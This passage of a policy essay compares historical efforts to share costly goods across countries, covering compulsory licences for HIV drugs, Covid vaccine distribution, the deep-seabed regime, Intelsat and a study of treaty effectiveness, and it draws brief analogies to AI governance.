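In November 2001 the WTO's members met in Doha and declared that TRIPS should not prevent governments from protecting public health. Each government could decide when to override a patent with a compulsory licence. TRIPS already allowed such licences, but poorer countries had feared punishment if they used them. The United States was in a weak position to object because a few weeks earlier, after anthrax letters had killed several Americans, its government had threatened to override the German company Bayer's patent on an antibiotic.

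Brazil issued a compulsory licence in 2007 for the HIV drug efavirenz, for which the American company Merck was charging it $1.59 a pill. The government turned down Merck's offer of a 30% discount and instead bought Indian copies for about $0.45 each, paying Merck a small royalty. For 75,000 patients taking one pill a day, the difference from Merck's original price came to about $31 million a year.

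Thailand issued several such licences in 2006 and 2007, and the drug company Abbott responded by withdrawing its applications to sell seven new medicines there. In a 2018 study, 't Hoen and others found 100 cases since 2001 in which a government had granted or considered a compulsory licence or a similar licence for its own use. Many governments acted more quietly than Thailand, telling suppliers in a letter that they could ignore a patent.

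A compulsory licence is little use to a country without a drug factory, and TRIPS required that drugs made under such licences mainly supply the home market. In 2003 the WTO created a procedure for exporting these drugs to countries that could not make their own. Only Rwanda has obtained medicine this way. Its supplier, the Canadian company Apotex, complained that the procedure was complex and did not use it again.

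### Who paid, and who made the drugs

Even $350 was many times what most African governments spent on health per person. In 2002 governments and private donors set up the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. In January 2003 President George W. Bush announced PEPFAR, an American programme with $15 billion over five years. PEPFAR at first bought mostly brand-name drugs. From 2004 American regulators checked generics for use abroad, even when a patent kept them off the American market, and this let PEPFAR buy far more treatment for the same money.

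In *A lifeline to treatment*, Waning, Diedrichsen and Moon (2010) used records of 17,646 donor-funded purchases of HIV drugs to measure how much of the supply came from India. Indian companies have provided more than 80% of donor-funded HIV drugs since 2006, according to *The 90 90 90 strategy to end the HIV Pandemic by 2030*.

There is good evidence that the money saved lives. In a 2012 study, Eran Bendavid and colleagues compared nine African countries where PEPFAR concentrated its work with eighteen others. They found that an adult's odds of dying between 2004 and 2008 were about 16% lower in the nine. The two groups had followed similar trends before the programme started, which makes it less likely that the nine would have improved faster anyway.

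India began granting full patents on medicines in 2005, so its companies could no longer copy new HIV drugs freely. The Medicines Patent Pool, which the UN-backed health agency Unitaid founded in 2010, offers another way to get generic versions made. A patent holder licenses its drug to the pool, and the pool lets several generic companies make it for an agreed list of countries. The pool is especially useful for pills that combine drugs from different companies, since a generic producer can get the necessary rights in one place. But patent holders join voluntarily and have a lot of influence over which countries are on the list.

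People died because of the delay. AIDS killed 2.1 million people in 2004, eight years after effective treatment appeared, according to UNAIDS's *Global HIV statistics* (2026). Cheaper drugs in 1996 could not have saved everyone, because many countries also lacked clinics, tests and staff. But donors had little reason to build clinics for treatment nobody could afford.

### South Africa's own refusal

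After the companies dropped their lawsuit, the South African government still did not supply HIV treatment. President Thabo Mbeki questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, and his health minister, Manto Tshabalala-Msimang, warned that the drugs were toxic while recommending garlic and beetroot. The government limited nevirapine, a drug that reduces the risk of a mother infecting her baby, to a few test sites, although the manufacturer had offered to supply it free for five years.

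The Treatment Action Campaign took the South African government to court, and in July 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to make nevirapine available in public hospitals. A wider treatment programme started only in 2004.

In 2008, Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated the harm caused by this refusal. They compared the number of people who received drugs between 2000 and 2005 with the number the government could reasonably have reached. *The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans* summarises their estimate that more than 330,000 people died for lack of treatment and about 35,000 babies were born with HIV. Deciding what was reasonable involves judgement, but the estimate already allows for a gradual start.

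*Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends*, a later modelling study covering a longer period, estimates that treatment prevented 1.72 million adult HIV deaths in South Africa between 2000 and 2014. Prompt action and high uptake could have prevented 2.20 million. The difference of 480,000 deaths reflects ordinary delays as well as deliberate obstruction.

South Africa's leaders gained little from withholding the drugs, so this was not elite capture in the usual sense. But their control over public hospitals was enough to keep treatment from everyone who depended on those hospitals. Patients could turn to an independent court. In a country without one, cheaper drugs and foreign aid might not have reached patients.

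### Treatment after the aid cuts

By the end of 2025, 32.1 million people were taking HIV drugs, or 78% of everyone living with the virus. The share among children with HIV was only 55%. UNAIDS estimates that AIDS deaths fell to 570,000 that year.

But the system still depended on donors, and in January 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid and began dismantling USAID. Other rich countries cut aid too. International funding for HIV fell from $8.8 billion in 2024 to $7.3 billion in 2025, according to UNAIDS's *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026). The Financial Express's *World risks HIV resurgence as funding falls* reports that total funding fell by only 6%, because affected countries spent more of their own money.

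Treatment held up better than prevention. The journalist Jennifer Rigby reported that the number of people on treatment still rose by 2.7%, though the usual increase was about 4%. The number who received preventive drugs at least once during the year fell by 38%, according to Frontline AIDS's *UNAIDS report raises urgent questions as global HIV response is hit*. One reason is that the United States soon exempted treatment from its freeze but allowed preventive drugs only for pregnant and breastfeeding women. In sub-Saharan Africa, 80% of the money for prevention had come from abroad.

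The cuts may not yet have affected the number of deaths, since untreated HIV usually takes years to kill. Testing fell by 22% in some of the worst-affected countries, so new infections may have gone undetected. Generic drug companies will keep selling at low prices as long as someone pays, but neither the Doha Declaration nor the Patent Pool obliges anyone to pay.

### Lenacapavir

The newest preventive drug reached poorer countries much faster than treatment had. Lenacapavir, made by the American company Gilead, is injected only twice a year and almost eliminated new infections in two large trials. In October 2024, before any regulator had approved the drug for prevention, Gilead licensed six generic companies to make it without paying royalties. American regulators approved Gilead's version in June 2025 and the first generic 16 months later, in November 2026 (Unitaid, *U.S. FDA approves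 first generic injectable lenacapavir for HIV prevention*, 2026).

The generic will cost $40 a year in 120 countries and territories. Gilead's list price in the United States is $28,218, about 700 times as much, according to *Approval of a cheap version of HIV-prevention shot lenacapavir raises hopes* (Ungar, 2026). Donors helped secure the low price in advance. The Gates Foundation gave Hetero, one of the Indian companies, upfront money and a guarantee of sales (O'Neill Institute, 2025). Other organisations made a similar deal with Dr. Reddy's, whose version the regulators have now approved.

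A made-up example shows why a sales guarantee lowers the price. Suppose a company must spend $20 million preparing to make a drug, and then $30 to make each patient's yearly supply. If it expects to sell 200,000 yearly supplies, it needs to charge $130 for each to cover its costs. If a donor guarantees sales of two million, it needs to charge only $40.

However, Gilead chose which countries its licence covered and left out Brazil, where people had taken part in the trials. UNAIDS reported in July 2026 that Brazil was considering a compulsory licence. Make Medicines Affordable's *Activists Demand $40-a-year Generic Price for Breakthrough HIV Prevention Drug* calls for the same price in all low- and middle-income countries. A Gilead spokesperson, quoted in Daily Sabah's *US FDA approves generic twice-yearly HIV prevention shot*, said the company believed it had enabled the fastest and most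 sustainable route to wider access.

The company has a good case on speed. Its choice of countries is easier to explain by its own income, because middle-income countries such as Brazil can pay more than $40. But even where the generic is legal, few people have received lenacapavir. UNAIDS said in July that the drug was reaching only a few thousand people. Donors plan to reach three million by 2028, but about 20 million need preventive drugs.

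### Covid vaccines: who bought first

The first Covid-19 vaccination outside a trial took place on 8 December 2020. By then rich countries had bought most of the early supply. Anthony So and Joshua Woo, in *Reserving Coronavirus Disease 2019 Vaccines for Global Access* (2020), counted 7.48 billion doses ordered by mid-November 2020. Just over half were for high-income countries, which have 14% of the world's people.

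Governments ordered far more doses than they needed partly because nobody knew which vaccines would work. If each of five candidates has a 50% chance of working, a country that orders only one has a 50% chance of ending up without a working vaccine. Ordering all five cuts that risk to about 3%, but if most of them work, the country ends up with several times the doses it needs.

COVAX, a purchasing scheme run by the World Health Organization (WHO) and two vaccine organisations, Gavi and CEPI, was supposed to solve this problem. Countries would pool their money to order a range of vaccines and share whichever succeeded. Donors would pay for the doses for 92 poorer countries. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, enough to vaccinate about 20% of people in each participating country.

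Rich countries had little reason to rely on COVAX, since they could afford to order several vaccines themselves and get them first. Many gave money to COVAX while competing with it for doses. COVAX also had to raise its money before it could sign large contracts, so it ordered late. It did not deliver its billionth dose until January 2022.

Export limits made the shortage worse. COVAX had counted on the Serum Institute of India, which was making AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence. In March 2021, as infections surged at home, India stopped almost all vaccine exports, and COVAX received no more from the institute until November. The United States used an emergency law to put its own orders first. The European Union required companies to get permission for exports, and Italy blocked a shipment to Australia.

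Having a vaccine factory did not guarantee a country vaccines either. In 2021 a South African plant was filling vials of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, and the company sent millions of them to Europe. South Africa had agreed in its purchase contract not to restrict exports.

### How many deaths wider supply would have prevented

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, modelled the epidemic in 185 countries and territories, excluding China. They fitted the model to each country's deaths, then ran it again without vaccines. They estimate that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths based on official Covid figures, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year. They prefer the second measure because many poorer countries record only a fraction of deaths.

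They then calculated what would have happened if every country had met the WHO's target of vaccinating 40% of its people by the end of 2021. These are their results by income group, based on excess deaths:

| Countries | Fully vaccinated by 8 December 2021 | Deaths that vaccines prevented | Further deaths preventable at 40% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 68.8% | 8,004,000 | About 20 |
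| Upper-middle-income | 50.1% | 4,230,000 | 51,110 |
| Lower-middle-income | 29.8% | 7,401,000 | 347,500 |
| Low-income | 3.6% | 180,300 | 200,000 |

Meeting the 40% target would have prevented another 599,300 deaths in all, while meeting only COVAX's own 20% target would have prevented 156,900. In low-income countries, reaching 40% would have more than doubled the number of lives vaccines saved.

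These figures are uncertain. In many countries the excess deaths are estimates from another model, and Watson and colleagues assumed that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines. They also scaled up each country's actual programme, so a country that started late in 2021 still started late in the calculation, although earlier doses would have prevented more deaths. Sam Moore and colleagues estimated that sharing vaccines equally between countries would have prevented about 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021.

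### The patent waiver

On 2 October 2020 India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend intellectual property rights on Covid vaccines, tests and treatments for the duration of the pandemic. They wanted the suspension to cover trade secrets as well as patents, so that companies anywhere could start production without seeking licences one at a time. More than 100 countries eventually supported some form of waiver. The European Union, Britain and Switzerland opposed it. In May 2021 the United States backed a waiver, but only for vaccines.

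One argument drug companies made against the waiver was that investors would be less willing to pay for research before the next pandemic if governments cancelled patents whenever a medicine became important. This argument was weaker than usual for Covid vaccines, because governments had already taken on much of the risk. The United States alone had committed more than $10 billion to developing and buying them by the end of 2020. Pfizer still took in about $37 billion from sales of its vaccine in 2021, far more than it needed to recover its costs.

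They also argued that patents were not what limited supply. A chemist can work out how to copy an HIV pill by analysing it. But the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines contain genetic material inside tiny droplets of fat, and a factory needs trained staff, special equipment and detailed instructions to make them consistently. Filters, plastic bags for growing cells and other supplies were also scarce.

In October 2020, Moderna promised not to enforce its Covid vaccine patents during the pandemic, yet no other company sold a copy of the vaccine in the following year. Afrigen, a South African company, made a small laboratory batch based on Moderna's vaccine in early 2022 without Moderna's help, but it still needed to test its vaccine in people and learn to make it on a large scale.

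However, companies that had the know-how could have taught others. AstraZeneca signed its agreement with the Serum Institute in June 2020, and the institute was supplying vaccines about seven months later. So a patent waiver in late 2020 would probably have added few doses in 2021 by itself, but requiring companies to share know-how, and funding factories, might have added many. A compulsory licence cannot require a company's engineers to train a competitor.

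The WTO reached its decision on 17 June 2022, twenty months after the request. For five years, it allows developing countries to authorise companies to make patented Covid vaccines without the patent holder's consent and to export any quantity. It does not cover tests or treatments, or require companies to disclose trade secrets. Members later failed to agree on extending it to treatments. By June 2022, the Serum Institute had stopped making AstraZeneca's vaccine for lack of orders. No country has used the decision.

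### The Pandemic Agreement

Poorer countries have some leverage over vaccine companies, which need their samples of new viruses. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO after learning that an Australian company had used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might never be able to buy. The dispute led to a 2011 agreement under which companies that use shared influenza samples promise some of their vaccines or other help in return.

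The WHO Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025, is meant to extend this exchange to other diseases. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous viruses and bacteria. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would give the WHO access to 20% of its vaccines, tests and treatments as it made them. At least half of that share would be free, and the rest would be sold at affordable prices. *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the treaty, reports the same split.

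Most importantly, the WHO would receive its share as doses were made, without having to wait for rich countries to finish. If factories made 500 million doses in a month, the WHO would get 100 million that month. By contrast, COVAX often received donated doses late and close to their expiry date. But the reserved share would not remove the danger of export bans. The United States, home to several of the largest drug companies, also left the WHO in January 2026.

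None of this is in force. Governments left the rules of the exchange to an annex, and they cannot sign the agreement until the annex is ready, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains. They missed their May 2026 deadline. On 13 November a ninth round of talks ended without a text, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that negotiators plan three more rounds before then. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

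The main dispute is over how to hold companies to the bargain. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want users to be able to download genetic sequences anonymously. Nobody could then tell which company had used a sequence and owed vaccines in return. But requiring users to register could slow research. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of Chinese scientists posting the virus's sequence on an open website. In September, member states were still negotiating even the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). Ramakrishnan wrote the article for a campaign group that supports binding duties on companies.

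### Why the HIV campaign achieved more

HIV campaigners had more time than Covid campaigners. People with HIV need drugs for life, so a victory in 2001 could still help most of those infected. The Covid waiver took less than two years to negotiate, which is quick for the WTO, but by then most of the deaths that vaccines could have prevented had already happened.

They also had companies ready to make the drugs. Cipla could offer a working product before the law changed in South Africa, and donors soon paid for it on a large scale. Ford, Calmy and Mills (2011) add in *The first decade of antiretroviral therapy in Africa* that doctors simplified treatment and trained nurses and other health workers to provide it.

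But the Serum Institute had the know-how, a licence and orders from COVAX, and its vaccines did not leave India for most of 2021. This suggests the biggest difference between the two cases was whether people in richer or more powerful countries wanted the same doses. Indian factories could make more HIV pills, so treating a patient in Malawi took nothing from a patient in Ohio. American voters could support cheap HIV drugs for Africa while giving up little themselves. In early 2021, sending a vaccine abroad meant someone at home waited longer, which few governments would accept.

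Like HIV drugs, AI models can be copied very cheaply. But running them takes chips, and when chips are scarce, poorer countries have to compete for them with users in rich countries, as they did for early Covid vaccines. Some proposals would therefore reserve part of the supply for poorer countries, as the Pandemic Agreement does for vaccines. Compulsory licences would be less useful, because companies protect their best models mainly by keeping the parameters secret, and a government that issued a licence would still have no way to obtain them.

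## The deep seabed and satellites: two attempts at shared ownership

Governments tried to agree on how to share the deep seabed and communications satellites before anyone firmly controlled them, whereas campaigners for cheap medicines had to bargain with companies that already owned the patents. The Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 put seabed minerals under the joint management of its members. Intelsat, founded in 1964, made its members part-owners of a satellite network.

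### Pardo's proposal

On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, the ambassador of newly independent Malta, told a United Nations committee that the ocean floor held immense wealth, mainly in potato-shaped nodules containing manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. The UN General Assembly's record, *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), gives the figures he took from a book by John Mero. By these figures, the Pacific's nodules held enough nickel for 150,000 years at the 1960 rate of use, and mining, shipping and processing a ton of nodules would cost about $28.50 and yield metal worth $40 to $100.

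Under a 1958 treaty, a coastal state's rights over the seabed extended as far as technology allowed anyone to exploit it. Pardo expected the advanced countries to use this wording to divide the ocean floor, as they had divided Africa. "The strong would get stronger, the rich richer," he said. He also warned that unrestricted mining would hold down the prices of metals that some countries depended on exporting.

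Arvid Pardo asked governments to declare the seabed beyond national limits the common heritage of mankind and to create an organisation to manage it, according to Elisabeth Mann Borgese's introduction to his *The Common Heritage* (1975). Buttigieg (2016) stresses in *Arvid Pardo* that Pardo avoided calling the seabed mankind's property. Nobody would own it, and the organisation would look after it as a trustee for living and future generations.

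The United States supported sharing at first. President Nixon announced his own seabed proposal in May 1970, a US Senate subcommittee heard. He wanted states to give up their claims beyond a depth of 200 metres and to collect royalties for poorer countries. That December, the General Assembly adopted the common heritage principle with no votes against.

The shared area had shrunk by the time governments agreed on a treaty. Coastal states had won control of resources within 200 nautical miles of their shores, including most offshore oil and gas. Buttigieg notes that Malta's draft would have made these states pay the international community in return, and would also have shared the fish beyond 200 miles. The 1982 Convention applied the common heritage principle only to minerals.

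### The seabed rules of 1982

Part XI of the Convention bars states and companies from claiming any of the international seabed. The International Seabed Authority acts for mankind and decides who may mine. Each member has one vote in its assembly.

The Authority was to have its own mining company, called the Enterprise. A private or state-owned miner had to propose an area big enough for two mines, divide it into halves of equal estimated value, and hand over its survey data for both. The Authority then chose one half to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Since the miner did not know which half it would keep, it had no reason to make one worse than the other.

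The Enterprise also needed money and know-how. Members were to lend it half the cost of its first mine, interest-free, and guarantee its loans for the rest. Miners had to let it use their technology on fair commercial terms if it could not buy equivalent equipment on the open market. This duty would last until ten years after the Enterprise began production. Miners could not use a supplier's technology unless the supplier promised to make it available to the Enterprise on the same terms.

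To protect countries that mined on land, the Convention capped seabed production of nickel. The ceiling for a given year was

$$C=(N_1-N_0)+0.6\,(N_t-N_1)$$

where $N_1$ is the world's nickel consumption in the year before seabed mining starts, $N_0$ is consumption five years before that, and $N_t$ is consumption in the year in question, all taken from a long-run trend. Suppose the three figures are 800,000, 700,000 and 900,000 tonnes. The ceiling is then 100,000 plus 60,000, or 160,000 tonnes. The Enterprise had first call on 38,000 of these, and no single operation could produce more than 46,500, so there would be room for two other full-sized mines and part of a third.

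Miners could pay the Authority a royalty of 5% of the value of their metal for ten years and 12% after that, or a smaller royalty plus a share of their profits. The Authority would distribute what was left after covering its own costs, giving particular consideration to developing countries.

### Why the industrial states refused

In April 1982, 130 states voted for the Convention and four, including the United States, voted against it. President Reagan announced in July that he would not sign. Britain and West Germany did not sign either, while France and Japan signed but delayed ratifying.

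American companies had spent years surveying the seabed and developing equipment. Under Part XI they would have had to equip a competitor that their own government was helping to finance, and compete with it under a production limit. Reagan also objected to the way the Authority would make decisions. A conference on the rules was due fifteen years after mining began. If it failed to agree within five years, three-quarters of the members could change the rules for everyone, and the Senate would have no chance to reject the change.

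The poorer countries made these demands because equal rights to the seabed would be worth little to them without equipment and trained staff. But they could not mine without the countries they were trying to bind. A United Nations conference document conceded that the Authority did not control the technology and would have to find a way to work with those who did.

The United States lost little by staying out of the Convention. In 1983 Reagan claimed a 200-mile zone for the country and said it would follow the Convention's navigation rules as existing international custom. The negotiators had tied seabed mining to navigation and coastal rights so that no state could pick only the parts it liked, but the United States did so anyway.

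By late 1993 enough states had ratified the Convention to bring it into force, nearly all of them developing countries. The Authority was about to open with no seabed miners among its main members and few countries able to fund it. In July 1994 the UN General Assembly adopted an agreement to rewrite Part XI, with universal membership as its stated aim. The International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) prints the old and new rules side by side. These are the main changes:

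| | 1982 | After 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners had to supply it to the Enterprise on request. | The Enterprise and developing countries buy it on the open market or find partners. |
| Production | A ceiling followed world nickel consumption. | There is no ceiling, but trade rules limit subsidies. |
| The Enterprise | Members paid for its first mine. | Members owe it nothing, and it must start through joint ventures. |
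| Royalties | The Convention fixed the rates. | The Authority sets rates similar to those for mines on land. |
| Changes to the rules | Three-quarters of members could impose them. | The Authority's smaller Council must approve them first. |

The agreement also reserved a seat on the Council for the United States and let groups of industrial states block the Council's decisions. Germany, Japan, Britain and France then joined, and the Convention now has 169 member states plus the European Union. President Clinton sent the Convention to the Senate in 1994, but the Senate has never voted on it. Developing countries therefore gave up the technology and the funding without getting the United States, the member they most wanted, to join.

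### What the Authority has shared

Nobody has mined the international seabed commercially, so the Authority has had no royalties to share. It has issued about thirty exploration contracts, and the fees help cover its running costs. Contractors have trained several hundred people from developing countries and handed over scientific data, some of which anyone can download.

A developing country may apply to explore a reserved area itself or sponsor a company that it "effectively" controls. Nauru and Tonga have sponsored subsidiaries of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, giving the firm unexpected access to areas that other miners had surveyed and given up for the benefit of poor countries. The two governments can expect some fees and payments, but most of any profit would go to the company's shareholders.

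The Authority has not yet set a royalty. One option its advisers modelled would start at 2% of the metal's value and rise to 6%, about half the 1982 rates. A mine selling $1 billion of metal a year would pay $20 million at first, or about $118,000 for each of 170 members, and $60 million later, or about $353,000 each. Before sharing the money, the Authority would deduct its own costs, which exceed $10 million a year. African governments have complained that such royalties are too low to compensate mankind for minerals that cannot be replaced.

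An equal split would also give Luxembourg as much as Nigeria, so the Authority's finance committee has considered formulas based on population and income. In simplified form, country $i$ gets a share

$$s_i\propto n_i\left(\frac{\bar y}{y_i}\right)^{\eta}$$

where $n_i$ is its population, $y_i$ its average income, $\bar y$ the world average, and $\eta$ a number that members would choose. Take two countries of equal size with average incomes of $1,000 and $16,000. If $\eta$ is 0 they receive the same amount. The poorer one gets four times as much if $\eta$ is 0.5, and sixteen times as much if it is 1. The choice matters a great deal to a poor country's share, but even a generous share of $20 million is a small sum.

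### American licences outside the Authority

In April 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. They are using a 1980 law that Congress passed as a stopgap while governments negotiated the Convention. The US government holds that seabed mining, like fishing, is a freedom of the high seas. The 1980 law taxed seabed mining at 0.75% of the metal's value to pay for sharing under a future treaty, but the tax lapsed in 1990. In his order, Trump only asked officials to study whether some form of international benefit sharing was feasible.

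The Metals Company, which had been waiting for the Authority to finish its mining rules, applied to the United States within days. In January 2026 the responsible agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), let companies apply for exploration and mining rights together. The company applied again the next day and enlarged its proposed mining area from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). Parts of that area overlap with areas its subsidiaries hold under contracts from the Authority. The leading applicant is the American subsidiary of a Canadian firm, although NOAA presented its rule as putting American companies first.

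In May 2026 the Authority still had no finished rules for mining, according to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026). Despite that headline, NOAA had only certified the application for further review. Two conservation groups sued in September, alleging that NOAA had certified an application without showing the public the studies behind it, as reported in Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The Metals Company expected the review to end in early 2027, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. By November it hoped for a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

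A company that mines under an American permit may have trouble processing or selling its metal in most of the world, because the Convention forbids its members to recognise mining rights from any source but the Authority. This rule deters companies only if governments enforce it. About forty governments want a pause or a ban on seabed mining, mostly for environmental reasons, and several large manufacturers have promised not to buy the metals for now. A ban would protect the seabed, but it would also mean that there is no mining revenue for countries to share.

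The United States is also opening its own seabed to mining. It planned to auction leases in waters near American Samoa on 19 November 2026, although the territory's governor called mining premature. Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, reported the next day that a company had bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres of federal waters, about 19 cents an acre. The common heritage principle does not apply to federal waters, so the income belongs to the United States.

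### The Moon and the high seas

The Moon Agreement of 1979 applied the same principle to the Moon and its resources. Members promised to set up rules for sharing those resources once mining was about to become feasible. Only about seventeen states belong, and none of them has sent people into space on its own. In 2015 the United States gave its companies the right to own what they extract in space. More than fifty countries have since signed the American-led Artemis Accords, which treat such extraction as lawful.

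The high seas treaty of 2023, in force since January 2026, includes common heritage among its principles. It also covers the genes of marine organisms, which are a closer parallel to AI. Companies can use these genes to develop medicines and other products, and once a gene's sequence is in a database, they need not take anything more from the sea. The treaty requires members to report what they collect and how they use it, and to deposit samples and sequences where others can access them.

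Members have not decided how companies or governments should pay for commercial use. In the meantime, each developed member contributes to the treaty's budget and pays an additional 50% of that amount into a fund. These payments are modest, but they do not depend on anyone finding a profitable gene, whereas members of the Seabed Authority have been waiting for their first royalty since 1994.

### Intelsat under American control

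In the early 1960s the United States was the only Western country able to launch communications satellites. Congress created a private company, Comsat, in 1962 to run the American part of a global system. In August 1964 the United States and ten other countries set up Intelsat to own the satellites jointly. Each member, usually through its national telephone company, invested in proportion to the long-distance traffic it expected to send.

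Comsat started with a 61% share, Western Europe had 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia shared the remaining 8.5%. Votes were proportional to investment. New members could take up to 17% in total, which would reduce existing shares proportionately but leave Comsat with at least 50.6%. Comsat also managed the system. Important decisions required its votes plus another 12.5%, so it could block any of them and needed the support of only a few European members to pass one.

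The Europeans accepted these terms partly because they had no rockets of their own that could launch the satellites. They also insisted that the arrangement be temporary, with talks on a permanent one before the end of the decade. Within a year they had a working service. Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, went up in April 1965 and could carry 240 telephone calls at once. By July 1969 Intelsat's satellites covered the world's main oceans and carried television pictures of the Moon landing.

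### How control and prices changed

The permanent agreements took effect in 1973, when Intelsat had more than eighty members. Each member's investment was now adjusted to match its actual use. An assembly of governments gave every country one vote on general policy. A board with weighted voting still made the business decisions, but no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. If nearly all the other board members agreed, they could outvote Comsat whatever its share. Intelsat's own staff gradually took over management. By the early 1980s Comsat's share had fallen to about a quarter, mainly because other countries' traffic had grown faster.

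Countries too small to earn a seat on the board could share one with neighbours. Their influence was still modest, since a member with the minimum investment owned only 0.05% of the system.

Matching ownership to use also removed the incentive to overcharge. Suppose a country accounts for 2% of the traffic and owns 2% of Intelsat. If Intelsat raises its charges by $50 million, that country pays $1 million more as a customer and gets $1 million back as an owner. Outside shareholders would gain from the same increase because they don't pay the charges.

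Intelsat's yearly charge for one end of a telephone circuit fell from $32,000 in 1965 to less than $5,000 in the early 1980s, or by about 95% after inflation. Much of the drop came from bigger satellites. Members paid the same for a circuit on a quiet route as on the busy North Atlantic routes, which helped poorer countries. Previously, a call between two African capitals might have had to go through London or Paris.

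A country needed a ground station to use the cheap circuits, and at first a station cost several million dollars. As with mobile phones later, the user's equipment could be a bigger obstacle than the network. But once a country had a station, it could find other uses for the satellites. In 1975 Algeria began renting Intelsat capacity to connect its towns in the Sahara, and other large developing countries did the same.

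American firms earned most of the money from building Intelsat's early satellites. The United States also controlled the rockets, so limiting Comsat's votes could not give other members an independent way into space. When France and West Germany wanted an American launch for their Symphonie satellite in the early 1970s, they had to agree not to use it to compete commercially with Intelsat. This strengthened the case for a European rocket, Ariane.

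### Privatisation

In the 1980s fibre-optic cables began to take over the busiest telephone routes, and private companies such as PanAmSat launched rival satellites. These companies complained that Intelsat, a treaty organisation owned by national telephone monopolies, had unfair advantages. By 2000 Intelsat had more than 140 members. That year Congress passed a law that threatened to restrict its access to the American market unless it became an ordinary company.

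On 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites to a private company, and its members received shares. A small intergovernmental body remained to make sure the company kept serving poor and isolated countries, some of which had guaranteed capacity and protection against price rises for about twelve years. Private equity funds bought the company in 2005 for about $3 billion plus its debts. At that price, a founding share of 0.05% would have been worth about $1.5 million. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in 2020, and a competitor, SES, bought it in 2025.

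Privatisation did less damage than it would have done in 1975, because by the time it happened most countries could choose between several satellite and cable companies. But members with little traffic gave up their votes on service and prices for a small amount of money. The United States got its way without having to leave Intelsat, because control over access to its market gave it enough influence to change the organisation from outside.

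### Why the United States joined one and not the other

Each Intelsat member paid for a share of a satellite system that it needed and could soon use, so the members did not have to agree on how to divide a fortune. In the seabed negotiations, governments argued for years over income that has still not appeared, and the poorer ones met resistance when they asked for control before they had anything to offer the miners. The Soviet reply to the Baruch Plan had met similar resistance in 1946 because it asked the United States to give up its bombs before any controls were working.

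But more modest demands might not have brought the United States into the seabed treaty. It stayed out even after 1994, when the other members had met most of its objections. The two technologies also gave it different reasons to cooperate. A satellite over the Atlantic can carry telephone calls between continents only if a willing partner on the other side has a ground station. A mining company needs a ship and a legal title that buyers will accept, but it can operate without help from countries like Malta or Nigeria. American leaders also wanted a Western satellite network during the Cold War, when they were worried about Soviet competition.

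Some proposals for a jointly owned AI project are modeled on Intelsat, with the leading country holding the largest share. But an AI company can sell abroad without making foreign governments part-owners, and it can use its models at home even if it has no foreign customers. Partners would therefore have to contribute something the company lacks, such as electricity, capital or the machines that make advanced chips. The Netherlands, which makes the most advanced of these machines, could ask for a substantial share. Malawi would have to rely on a guaranteed minimum, and would need to secure it in writing while the other countries still needed its signature.

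## How often treaties and public campaigns work

The Montreal Protocol and the campaign for cheap HIV drugs are well known partly because they succeeded, so they may make treaties and campaigns look more effective than they usually are. Some researchers have compared dozens or hundreds of cases to correct for this. These comparisons leave out a lot of detail, and their results are mostly less hopeful.

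### What 224 studies found

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) looked for every statistical study of whether a treaty had achieved its aims. They went through 24,096 records and found 224 such studies. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, Nautilus' interview with team member Mathieu Poirier. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

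The studies measured different things, such as pollution, trade and torture. To compare them, the team converted each result into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). For example, if one treaty cut pollution by an estimated 4%, with a standard error of 2 points, and another raised trade by an estimated 30%, with a standard error of 15 points, both results have a z-statistic of 2, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance.

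Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports how many of the treaties had enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion:

| Field | Treaties | With enforcement | Measurable progress towards their aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Yes |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security | 28 | 0 | No |

Some treaties are associated with worse outcomes. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, links the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to an increase in child labour, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade treaty, to a reduction in child labour.

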